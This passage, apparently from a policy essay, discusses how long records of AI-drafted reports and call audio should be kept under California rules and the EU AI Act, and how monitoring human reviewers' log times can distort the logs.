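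California also bars vendors from selling this material or sharing it for their own purposes. They may access it to improve accuracy and refine the system, so a witness's words could help develop a commercial product. In Europe, data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, so the duty to log doesn't permit a call centre to keep everything forever.

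Retention is easiest to justify for the first draft of a record that someone could use against a person. The text takes up almost no storage, it mostly concerns people whom the final report already names, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it after a software update. Keeping audio is harder to justify because it records bystanders, children and what happens inside people's homes. One compromise is to keep the audio until the deadline for a complaint or an appeal has passed. Some people would lose their best evidence if a problem came to light later, but this would avoid storing every conversation indefinitely.

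Detailed logs of reviewers' behaviour let employers monitor staff second by second. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It doesn't settle whether a supervisor may use approval times to decide whom to discipline or promote.

Monitoring individuals through their logs can also make the logs less reliable. An operator who knows that approvals under two minutes attract attention can leave each draft open for two minutes while doing something else, and an officer can play the footage with the sound off. Checking would then look better in the logs while the number of missed errors stayed the same, and the organisation would lose one of its few warning signs. A centre could avoid some of this by looking at review times and replays for whole teams, and opening an individual's log only when a comparison with the recording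 has found a serious error.
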